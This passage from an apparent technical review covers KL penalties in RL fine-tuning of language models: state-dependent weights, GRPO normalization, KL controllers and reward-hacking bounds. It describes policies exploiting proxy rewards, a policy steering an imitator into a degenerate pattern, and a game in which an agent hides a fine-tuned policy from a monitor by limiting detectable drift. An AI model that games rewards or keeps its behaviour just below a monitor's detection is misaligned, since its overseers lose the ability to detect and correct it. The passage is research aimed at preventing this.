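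If the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference, the same inequality closes the loophole in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, because a small χ² allows only a small gain in proxy reward. In the example with tail t⁻³, moving the threshold from a thousand to a million reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises χ² from 100,000 to 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on the bound in five settings, including the traffic simulation. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits political costs. In a simulation of diabetes patients, the proxy gives more weight to the price of insulin than to health. The RLHF setting uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In a toy grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.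 The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty weight. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
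| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Most of the improvement in the glucose simulator came from penalizing the states the policy reached, and little from replacing KL with χ². A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In RLHF, the difference between KL and χ² was smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the support for χ² in language models is mainly theoretical.

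Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty of the usual kind on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in general. In their counterexample, the reference policy leaves a good state for a bad one with a small probability at each step, and the trained policy doubles that probability. If the probability rises from 1% to 2% and the discount factor is 0.99, the divergence is 0.004 nats per step, but the good state's share of the time spent in the two states falls from 50% to 33%.

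For a chatbot that writes a single response, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools, but this depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, randomness in the tools' results cancels out of the ratio of the transcript's probabilities under the two policies, so the KL divergences of the actions still add up to that of the whole transcript. The two penalties differ when many transcripts can lead to the same state, such as the same contents of a disk.

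The bound protects against a loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy raises the bound above zero. Computing the bound also requires r, which a developer can't measure without the true reward. The penalty weights in the table were also selected using the true reward, as the ones that gave the best result.

χ² is also hard to estimate. Outside language models, the usual method is to train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and to calculate the ratio from its output. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the discriminator in the original code had barely learned. In the traffic simulation, its loss stayed near 1.4, the same as for a network that always outputs 50–50. The occupancy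 results in the table may therefore come from a poor estimate of the divergence. More thorough training brought the loss below 0.2 and reduced visits to states that the reference never reached, but took more computation. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, longer training barely improved the loss, so the researchers stopped it early. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

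Liu, Sun and Zheng also propose a different objective, which maximizes the worst-case return over every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. The result resembles the χ² penalty, but it first subtracts the squared gain in standardized proxy reward from χ². Training on this objective gave better worst-case returns than the original method, although it too required a search to choose r.

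Language models need no discriminator, because both policies' probabilities can be computed exactly. The average ratio is still hard to estimate from samples. In the database example, the deletion appears in one response in a hundred, with a ratio of 10 million. A batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing it, and if it does, the estimate of χ² is close to zero. Developers often clip extreme log-ratios to keep training stable. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that clipping reduces sampling noise but adds an error that more data doesn't remove. Clipping log-ratios at 5 would cut the deletion's measured contribution to the KL from 0.15 nats to 0.04, so clipping weakens the penalty most for the rarest behaviour.

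### When the reference is only an imitation

The discussion so far has treated the reference as a policy worth staying close to. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model's reference is a learned imitation of people, and that being close to the imitation doesn't imply being close to the people. If people never take some action but the imitation gives it a probability of 1%, a policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the people.

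An imitator is most likely to leave such gaps in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that averages over every computable model of human behaviour, giving more weight to shorter programs and to those that predicted the past well. Any of these models can be altered to behave the same until some event E occurs and to maximize reward from then on. If E has never happened, the altered model fits the data as well as the original, and its weight is lower only because its program is longer. If the extra code takes 100 bits, the altered model keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight, and a policy that follows it incurs a KL penalty of at most 100 · log 2, or 69 nats, over its lifetime. On a task of 100,000 tokens, this is less than 0.001 nats per token.

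More data about people doesn't change the bound. It only makes simple events that have never happened harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows extremely slowly.

They looked for the same pattern in a real model. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and a policy built on Mixtral played a teacher. The teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They gave the teacher a hard KL budget for the whole conversation because a fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a good enough strategy, or the penalty was so large that learning never started.

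With a budget of 20 nats for 256 tokens, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and once both sides had stopped talking, Mixtral itself predicted more empty replies. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few turns and almost none afterwards. With 10 nats it did the same less reliably. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student like this. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

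The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can incur a KL penalty once to steer an imitator into a simple pattern, then stay there with little further penalty. It doesn't show that a policy waits for an unprecedented event, or that behaviour close to the maximum reward is always simple. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, and real models may generalize better or worse from the same data.

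Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL penalty but change the reference. Their cautious reference gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. These probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the KL divergence to this reference is at least as large as the divergence to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a small ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic.

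### Three meanings of a risky context

In these arguments, researchers use the word "risk" for three different dangers. The proxy reward may be unreliable in a context, a mistake there may be harmful or irreversible, or the reference policy may be unreliable there.

An unreliable reward calls for a larger β. Tang and colleagues bound how far the reward model's average error can grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. The bound is the root-mean-square error on that data times √(1 + χ²). If that error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.11 for the change in synonyms and 32 for the database deletion. Errors on this scale can't exceed 1, so the second bound sets no limit. Conversely, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that, for image models, a penalty only slows learning where the proxy ranks outputs correctly. That is right as far as reward hacking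 is concerned, but a penalty may still be worth having there to prevent forgetting.

A harmful mistake calls for a larger β only if the proxy reward leaves out the harm and the reference policy mostly avoids the mistake. Suppose the reference runs a destructive command 5% of the time and the reward correctly scores it 1 lower than the alternatives. At β = 1, the optimal policy runs the command 1.9% of the time, and at β = 0.2 only 0.04%. The smaller β is safer here because the larger one keeps the policy closer to the reference, which runs the command more often.

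Where a larger β is right, the increase can be modest. A mistake that is 10,000 times as harmful should be about 10,000 times as rare. In the database example, lowering the mistake's probability from 1% to one in a million requires a β only 2.3 times as large, assuming the size of the proxy's error stays the same.

An unreliable reference usually calls for a smaller β, provided the reward is good enough to correct it. If the reference gives the right action a probability of 1%, a large β keeps that action rare. But lowering β can't fix every error in the reference. He and colleagues note that two outputs with equal proxy rewards keep the probability ratio the reference gave them, whatever the value of β. A good image that the reference rarely produces therefore stays rare relative to an equally rewarded common one unless the reference itself is changed. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues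 describe is another exception because it is uncertain rather than wrong, and a smaller β would give the policy more room to exploit that uncertainty. A larger β limits the exploitation but can't push a bad action below the probability the imitator gives it.

The three conditions often occur together. When an agent encounters an unfamiliar error on a live server, the reward model probably wasn't trained on anything similar, a wrong command could destroy data, and the reference policy has no relevant training either. A detector that measures only how unfamiliar the context is can't distinguish an unreliable reward, which calls for a larger β, from an unreliable reference, which often calls for a smaller one.

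## The mathematics of a penalty that varies with the state

Replacing β with β(s) changes the theory very little when the weight depends only on the prompt, more when the weight varies from token to token, and still more when it depends on the response the model has just written.

### One weight per prompt

Take the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as one action. With a weight for each prompt, training maximizes the average over prompts of

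E[r(x, y)] − β(x) · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Each prompt's term involves only the policy's probabilities on that prompt, so the earlier derivation applies to each prompt separately:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β(x)) / Z(x)

Only the ratio of reward to penalty weight matters, so a developer can implement any β(x) by keeping a uniform β and multiplying the reward by β/β(x).

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use this equivalence to analyze a different training goal. Some developers maximize pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. With a uniform β, the best policy for pass@k turns out to be the best policy for ordinary reward with the weight

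β(x) = β / (k · (1 − p*(x))^(k−1))

where p*(x) is the success rate after training. With k = 2 and β = 0.5, a prompt that the reference policy solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, and a prompt that it solves 10% of the time gets 0.48. An objective can therefore contain a varying penalty that nobody wrote into it. This one depends on difficulty and not on risk. It is weakest on problems the model rarely passes, where a trick may account for most of the passes.

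The equivalence holds for the optimum but not for every step of training. Rescaling the reward gives each prompt the same objective as changing the penalty weight, but multiplied by β/β(x). This factor would not matter if the policy could set its probabilities on each prompt independently. A neural network shares parameters across prompts, so the factor determines how much each prompt counts when gradients from different prompts conflict. With a rescaled reward, a tightly anchored prompt counts for less, and training on other prompts can change the policy's behavior on it. For risky prompts, raising β(x) is therefore probably safer than rescaling the reward.

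### One budget or many limits

There is a good argument for a single β. Suppose a developer wants the highest average reward for an average KL divergence of at most Δ nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the solution is the usual exponential tilt with one multiplier for all prompts, set so that the average KL divergence equals Δ.

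At the optimal policy for a prompt with weight β(x), a little more drift from the reference raises the reward by β(x) per nat. If two prompts had different weights, the developer could move some KL from the prompt with the smaller weight to the one with the larger weight and gain reward without increasing the total KL. The weights must therefore be equal at the optimum, so one multiplier is enough. The developer still has to choose Δ or β. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives a single β as the value that yields the most reward per unit of statistical distinguishability from the reference.

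Even when the KL penalty has the same weight β on every prompt, the optimal policy drifts further from the reference where there is more reward to gain. At β = 1, on a prompt where half of the reference's responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the optimal policy succeeds 73% of the time and drifts by 0.11 nats. On a prompt where only 1% of responses earn the reward, it drifts by 0.01 nats. For small drifts, the KL divergence is approximately the variance of the reward under the reference divided by 2β².

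Anyone who wants to vary β must therefore reject a premise of this argument, by holding either that the reward is wrong in some contexts or that a nat of drift is worse in some contexts than in others. If a nat of drift on prompt x has weight c(x), and the budget limits the average of c(x) · KL, the same reasoning gives β(x) = β · c(x).

A developer can also replace the shared budget with a separate limit ε(s) on the KL divergence in each state. *Train Once, Get a Family* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes such pointwise limits for agents that learn from recorded data and then keep learning by acting. The reference is the behaviour policy, which produced the data. The advantage A(s, a), an estimate of how much better an action is than the current policy's average, takes the place of the reward.

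Each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier μ(s). Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

d(s) · A(s, a) − μ(s) · [log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + 1] − ν(s) = 0

where d(s) is the share of the data in state s, and ν(s) keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Solving for π gives

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/β(s)) / Z(s), with β(s) = μ(s)/d(s)

Pointwise limits thus produce one penalty weight per state. (Wang and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight.) Tightening the limit at a state raises its weight. If the limit is too loose to matter, the weight is zero and the policy takes the best action.

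Wang and colleagues also prove that for any average budget, some set of pointwise limits does at least as well, and they conclude that state-dependent weights raise the upper bound on performance. But their lemma shows that a policy meets the average budget exactly when it meets some set of pointwise limits with the same average. The best set of limits with that average can therefore only match the average constraint, and a badly chosen set does worse. Their method did improve on existing algorithms in tests, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

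The theorem concerns the proxy reward, which training optimizes, but a varying weight has to be justified by its effect on the true reward. In the earlier example with safe and risky prompts, the uniform penalty gave an average proxy reward of 0.45. Varying the weights at the same average KL lowered the proxy reward to 0.36 and raised the true reward from 0 to 0.26. Developers should expect a well-chosen β(s) to lower the proxy reward, so a worse training curve is not evidence against it.

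### GRPO's uniform penalty is not uniform

GRPO divides the rewards on each prompt by their standard deviation but usually does not rescale the KL penalty, so many developers who set a single β already have one that, in effect, varies between prompts.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the optimum when the reward is 0 or 1. If the policy that generated the responses succeeds with probability p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). A success and a failure then differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)) after normalization instead of by 1. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the optimal policy is the one for the raw reward with the weight

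β · √(p(1 − p))

The table shows the result for β = 1 if the first update, starting from the reference, reaches its optimum.

| Success rate of the reference | Effective weight | Success rate after training, raw reward | Success rate after training, normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 23% | 76% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 2.7% | 99.6% |

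Real runs are less extreme because GRPO estimates the spread from a small group. In a group of 16, the smallest nonzero spread is 0.24, which occurs when only one response succeeds or only one fails. When the spread is nonzero, the effective weight therefore varies only between 0.24β and 0.5β. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, the normalized rewards are all zero, and only the pull toward the reference affects the update on that prompt.

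Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan trajectories, points out that its β was tuned with this amplification in place. Removing the division without compensating for it would let the penalty dominate.

According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the reference policy is about 1/(2β²) on every prompt when rewards are normalized. With raw rewards, it is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the reference policy's success rate on the prompt. With normalization, equal penalty weights therefore limit drift roughly equally across prompts. These approximations are accurate only for large β. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy succeeds almost every time, so its drift is close to −log p and again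 depends on the prompt.

The spread of rewards is a poor guide to risk. In *Plan-R1*, groups that contained unsafe trajectories had a larger spread than safe ones, so their rewards counted for less in GRPO relative to the penalty. This tightened the anchoring in dangerous situations, even though the reward correctly marked the unsafe trajectories down and the policy needed to learn from it. *Plan-R1* remedied this by dividing by a fixed constant instead of the spread.

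The penalty's effect also depends on where it enters the code. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) multiplies the gradient of the reward but not that of the KL term. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalizing would divide both by the same number. But the penalty would then alter the group's mean and spread, and drift at a few tokens would be penalized at every token in the response.

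Normalization can also silently undo a deliberate β(x). If a developer implements it by multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by a constant, their spread scales by the same constant, and dividing by the spread cancels it. Matrenok and colleagues therefore apply their multiplier after normalization when they adapt GRPO to 0-or-1 rewards. Changing β(x) in the penalty itself also avoids the problem.

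### Deriving the weight from reward error

If the aim is to protect against an unreliable reward, the size of the error should determine the weight. Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error e. The KL divergence from any policy π to the tilted policy π_ref · exp(λe)/Z can't be negative. Written out for a state s and any λ above 0, this fact becomes

E_π[e] ≤ KL(s)/λ + (1/λ) · log E_ref[exp(λe)]

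where KL(s) is the divergence of π from the reference in that state, and the subscripts show which policy chooses the actions. Now suppose that under the reference the error has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale σ(s). This means that log E_ref[exp(λe)] is at most λ²σ(s)²/2 for every λ, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ(s). Then

E_π[e] ≤ KL(s)/λ + λσ(s)²/2

For a fixed λ, the last term doesn't depend on the policy. Maximizing the proxy reward minus KL/λ therefore maximizes a guaranteed minimum for the true reward, and 1/λ is the penalty weight. The bound is tightest at λ = √(2·KL(s))/σ(s), which gives

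β(s) = σ(s) / √(2 · KL(s))

and limits the average error to σ(s) · √(2 · KL(s)). At a drift of 0.5 nats, β(s) equals σ(s), so a state where the error has a scale of 0.5 needs five times the weight of a state where it is 0.1. Mroueh's 2024 paper applies the same inequality to the reward itself. Under the same condition on its tails, no algorithm can raise a reward by more than σ√(2·KL), which helps explain why the square root of the KL divergence appears in the curves of Gao and colleagues.

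The formula isn't a recipe, because KL(s) itself depends on β(s). For small drifts, KL(s) is about v²/(2β²), where v is the spread of the proxy reward under the reference. Inserting this turns the current β into β · σ/v. A program that kept updating β this way would raise it without limit wherever σ exceeds v, and keep lowering it wherever σ is smaller. A more stable approach is to choose the largest average error a developer will accept, e_max, and limit the drift in each state to

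KL(s) ≤ e_max² / (2σ(s)²)

With e_max = 0.1, this allows 0.5 nats where σ is 0.1 and 0.02 nats where σ is 0.5. The limit applies at each state separately, so each state again gets its own multiplier.

The bound is also pessimistic, since it covers the case where the policy moves directly toward the largest errors. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed under the reference, with standard deviations τ and σ. A response whose proxy score is d above average then has an expected true reward that is d · τ²/(τ² + σ²) above average. A developer who would use β₀ with a perfect reward should therefore use β₀ · (1 + σ²/τ²). The weight doubles when σ equals τ and is five times as large when σ is twice τ.

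Here the weight grows with the variance of the error. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) derives a similar rule for single tokens by minimizing the noise in DPO's comparison of two responses while holding the total signal fixed. The best weight for a token is then proportional to the variance of the noise in its reward, divided by the size of that reward. Theory therefore supports a larger weight where the error is larger, but the exact rule depends on what the developer assumes about the error.

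With heavy-tailed errors there is no finite σ, and the bound guarantees nothing. Even with bounded errors, σ(s) can be impossible to measure. In the earlier database example, suppose the proxy overrates the deletion by 1 and is right about everything else. The reference deletes the database with probability one in a billion, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.00003, and an ordinary sample would contain no error. The sub-Gaussian scale is 0.16, about 5,000 times larger, because it must also cover policies that make the deletion common. A β(s) based on the observed spread would be close to zero in the state where the developer most needs a strong penalty.

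The mean-zero assumption is harmless for single responses, because adding a constant to every reward on a prompt does not change the optimal policy. But in a task with several steps, the policy can learn to reach a state more often because the proxy overrates it.

### Weights that vary within a response

When the state includes the tokens written so far, the penalty's weight can change at every token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Young, Wells, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setting with a uniform weight, where the agent earns rewards over time and incurs a KL penalty in each state it visits.

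To extend this to β(s), let V(s) be the best achievable total of future rewards minus future penalties from state s. Let Q(s, a) be the same total after taking action a, including the immediate reward but not the penalty at s itself. Choosing an action is then the single-response problem again, with Q in place of the reward:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β(s))

V(s) = β(s) · log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β(s))

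These values are computed backward from the end of the task. V(s) is close to the average of Q under the reference when β(s) is very large, and close to the highest Q available when β(s) is very small. If the reference chooses equally between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, V(s) is 0.52 at β(s) = 5, 0.62 at β(s) = 1 and 0.86 at β(s) = 0.2. The weight in one state therefore affects earlier choices, and the policy has an incentive to seek out states where β(s) is small.

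With a uniform β and a single reward at the end, the V terms cancel when the token probabilities are multiplied together, leaving π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z for the whole response. When β depends on the state, each difference between successive values of V is divided by its own β(s), so the terms no longer cancel. Rescaling the final reward for each prompt can't reproduce the result.

DPO has the same problem. Its Z terms still cancel if the weight β(x) depends only on the prompt, as in the version of DPO by Matrenok and colleagues. With a weight for each token, every position has its own Z, and these terms don't fully cancel because the two responses pass through different contexts once they diverge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is therefore an approximation. They limit the leftover term by bounding the token weights and normalizing them within each response.

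Many GRPO implementations also leave out part of the objective by including only the token's own penalty in its update. An early token affects which contexts come later, and therefore later penalties. Yao and colleagues show that, for a uniform penalty, the update for token i should subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios for token i and all later tokens. Adding the later terms lowered drift in their mathematics experiments and raised pass@16 in the main experiment with a large model.

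With a state-dependent penalty, the sum becomes

Σ_{j≥i} β(s_j) · log(π(a_j|s_j)/π_ref(a_j|s_j))

and leaving out the later terms has a larger effect. The penalty then resists drift once the model is in a risky context but provides no signal about the earlier choice that led there. This removes the incentive to seek loosely tied states, but it also means that the formulas for V and π* no longer describe what training optimizes.

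### Spending a KL budget token by token

A developer can also fix the total KL divergence for a response and let the weight at each token follow from what remains. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do this when generating text, without any training. They combine a strong "risky" model, which may have memorized copyrighted books, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's is at most k_t nats:

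p_t ∝ p_safe^(λ/(1+λ)) · p_risky^(1/(1+λ))

This distribution is the usual exponential tilt, with the safe model as the reference, log(p_risky/p_safe) as the reward, and 1 + λ as the penalty weight β(s). The multiplier λ rises when the budget k_t is tight, so β(s) varies from token to token.

Since the divergences at successive tokens add up, the whole response stays within K nats if the token budgets do. The simplest plan gives each of T tokens the same k = K/T. But this wastes budget on tokens where the two models agree anyway, so the researchers let the unspent part accumulate. The budget at token t, counting from zero, is

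k_t = max(0, (t + 1) · k − nats already spent − prefix debt)

With k = 0.5 and no prefix debt, if the first ten tokens use 0.1 nats each, the eleventh can use up to 4.5 nats. The prefix debt reduces the budget for prompts that look memorized. It is the average of the five largest log-ratios of the risky model's probability to the safe model's across the prompt's tokens. With a debt of 3 nats, the first six tokens have no budget and come from the safe model alone. This early restriction is useful because copying tends to begin early in a response.

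The researchers compared the banking rule with a fixed cap per token and with a single total allowance that the risky model could use at any point until the allowance ran out. Banking gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than either. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, the full method scored 0.53 for factual accuracy among settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, compared with 0.44 for the next best method.

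This is good evidence that a fixed KL budget achieves more when it is distributed unevenly, but not for tightening the limit where risk is high. The researchers found that the two models diverge most on copyrighted passages, and banking makes more budget available at such spikes. Only the debt tightens the limit in response to risk. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 5%, so that copying one with certainty uses 3 nats. A fixed cap of 0.5 nats per token would hold each token's probability to at most 38%. With banking, 100 tokens that use none of the budget would save enough for the risky model to copy about 20 tokens in a row with certainty, so a limit on the total can't rule out a short burst of copying.

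### When the weight depends on the response

A developer might want to penalize drift more for particular responses, for example those on which several reward models disagree. The weight is then w(x, y) instead of β(x), and the objective for one prompt is the average under π of

r(x, y) − w(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − ν(x))/w(x, y) − 1)

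where ν(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If w is the same for all responses, ν contributes a common factor that disappears into Z. Otherwise ν has a different effect on each response and has to be found numerically.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) proposes a weight proportional to the variance σ² of the reward estimate for each response. The paper gives the optimum as proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(βσ²)), which omits ν. This can't be right in general, because adding 10 to every reward on a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the probabilities in the formula whenever σ² differs between responses. The training method optimizes the penalized objective directly, so the mistake affects the interpretation of the method more than its use.

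A response-dependent penalty can also push the policy away from the reference instead of anchoring it. Suppose the reference gives two responses 50% each, both earn the same reward, and their weights are 1 and 0.1. A penalty β(x) would leave the policy at the reference. With the response-dependent weights, the optimal policy gives the heavily weighted response only 21%, because lowering its probability makes its log-ratio negative, and the large weight turns that into a bonus. The total penalty is −0.15, which is a net bonus. The developer may want the policy to move away from responses with uncertain rewards, but the penalty achieves this by acting as a hidden reward.

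GARDO, a method for image models by He and colleagues, has a weight of this kind. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of generated images with the most suspicious proxy scores. In an idealized single-response version where the set of penalized responses is fixed, nothing would spread probability among the unpenalized responses, so the optimum would give their entire share to the highest-scoring one. GARDO's separate bonus for diverse images works against such a collapse.

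Matrenok and colleagues meet the same difficulty with graded rewards, such as the share of tests that a program passes. They can use an effective weight that varies with the response's reward to describe the policy that maximizes the highest score in k attempts. But training with that weight would lead to a different policy, so they transform the reward instead. The same approach works for risk. Subtracting a cost c(x, y) from the reward and keeping the weight β(x) gives the optimum π_ref · exp((r − c)/β(x))/Z, which equals the reference policy whenever r − c is the same for all responses.

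## KL controllers and trust regions

Developers usually can't know a good value for even a single β before training starts, and without one, a formula for β(s) is little help. Several methods therefore adjust the anchoring during training. Some use a feedback rule to change β and keep the KL divergence near a target, some update the reference policy to follow the model, and some use a trust region to limit how far each update moves the policy. Most of these methods vary the anchoring over time, and only some trust regions also vary it between contexts.

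### Feedback control of β

The paper that introduced PPO, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), describes a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping. After each update, a rule compares the average KL divergence d between the old and new policies with a target:

- if d is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β
- if d is above the target multiplied by 1.5, double β

The penalty performed worse than clipping, and the paper includes it mainly as a baseline. The penalty measures divergence from the previous policy, so its β controls the size of each step, not the total drift.

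In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues controlled the distance to a fixed reference instead. They were training a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. This made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let β follow from it:

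e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The error e is limited to 20% in either direction, so β changes by at most 2% per step. Doubling β takes at least 35 steps, and a tenfold increase takes at least 117. A policy whose KL is ten times the target gets the same correction as one whose KL is 20% above it. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same rule with 0.2 in place of 0.1, so β can change by up to 4% per step.

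A KL target in nats transfers between projects more easily than a value of β, because the controller adjusts β to the scale of the reward. When β settles, the resulting policy is the solution for an average KL budget, with one multiplier, β, for all prompts.

But the rule also lowers β whenever the KL divergence is below the target, even if the policy has nothing useful left to learn. With a reward model, the policy then keeps drifting until the divergence reaches the target. With a 0-or-1 reward, a policy might solve every problem at 2.3 nats and stop drifting. If the target is 6 nats, β then falls by 2% per step and is about 24,000 times smaller after 500 steps. If the policy starts to drift again, for instance because the prompts change, restoring the old β takes another 510 steps.

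Control engineers call this problem windup, and a lower limit on β prevents it. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, uses the update β ← β · exp(α · (KL − KL_target)) and keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. Larger errors also change β more under this rule. With α = 0.1, a KL 10 nats above the target multiplies β by 2.7 in a single step.

KL controllers have become less common. Lambert describes a return to fixed values of β and notes that TRL, a widely used training library, removed its adaptive controller in a rewrite. Some projects still adapt β, as Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) did in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* when they trained small models with GRPO to analyze scientific arguments.

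### PID control

A controller can respond to the sum of past errors (integral control), to the current error (proportional control) or to how fast the error is changing (derivative control). A PID controller combines all three. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard method for learning a penalty multiplier is purely integral. It raises the multiplier a little after each violation of a limit and lowers it a little when the policy is within the limit. The multiplier is therefore still low when a violation begins and still high after it ends, so the policy swings back and forth across the limit. Adding proportional and derivative terms damped these swings in simulated robot tasks.

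Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a "log-space proportional controller", but each step adds about 0.1 · e to log β, so log β is a running sum of past errors. In Stooke and colleagues' terms, this is integral control, and it can overshoot as other integral controllers do.

Maity (2026), in *SAFE*, used a PID controller to set a KL threshold τ for a language model. The error is the growth of the smoothed reward per step, minus a target of 0.001. The controller raises τ when the reward is growing faster than this and lowers it when growth slows, keeping τ between 0.1 and 0.6. A further multiplier loosens the limit early in training and tightens it on plateaus. Below τ there is no penalty. Above it, the penalty is

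λ · (KL − τ)² · max(0.5, 2.0 / (H + 0.1))

where H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over tokens. At an entropy of 4 the last factor is 0.5, and at an entropy of 0.5 it is 3.3, so the penalty is strongest when the policy has become nearly deterministic.

Maity trained Qwen 2.5 3B for 2,000 steps on prompts from a public human preference dataset. SAFE's average reward was 0.725, compared with 0.689 for ordinary PPO. PPO's reward fell by more than 20% twice, and SAFE's never did. In the last 50 steps the two were almost equal, at 0.729 and 0.726, so SAFE made training smoother more than it improved the final policy. SAFE also replaces PPO's single value estimate with a pessimistic combination of two, and Maity didn't test the components separately.

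All these rewards are proxy rewards, and Maity acknowledges that SAFE's resistance to reward hacking is only a hypothesis. There is reason to doubt it, because the proxy reward often rises quickly when a policy finds a new way to exploit it, and this controller loosens the limit when the reward rises quickly. The entropy factor counteracts this only if the exploit also makes the policy more deterministic.

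The same experiments revealed a problem with the KL estimates that controllers depend on. In one run, the estimated KL divergence rose from −0.09 at step 1,400 to 2.89 at step 1,550, while the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41. Estimates from sampled tokens can be negative even though the true KL divergence can't. Maity blames the collapse on the controller, which loosened the penalty in response to the negative estimates. In another variant, the estimate averaged −0.24 over the whole run. Sampling noise should mostly cancel over 2,000 steps, so the code was probably comparing text from one version of the policy with probabilities from another. A controller that receives such an estimate will lower β no matter how far the policy has drifted.

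### Choosing β by detectability

A controller requires choosing a target instead of β. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* derives β from a game. An agent secretly deploys a fine-tuned policy in place of the reference and collects reward until a monitor, who sees only the outputs, detects the switch. If the monitor accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the best test takes about log(1/α)/KL responses on average to detect it. The agent's total reward is therefore proportional to the average reward divided by the KL divergence. The policy that maximizes this ratio is the usual exponential tilt, with β equal to the ratio.

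To find this β, the researchers do a complete training run for each trial value and compute the resulting policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence. If the result is positive, they raise β, and if it is negative, they lower it, halving the remaining interval each time.

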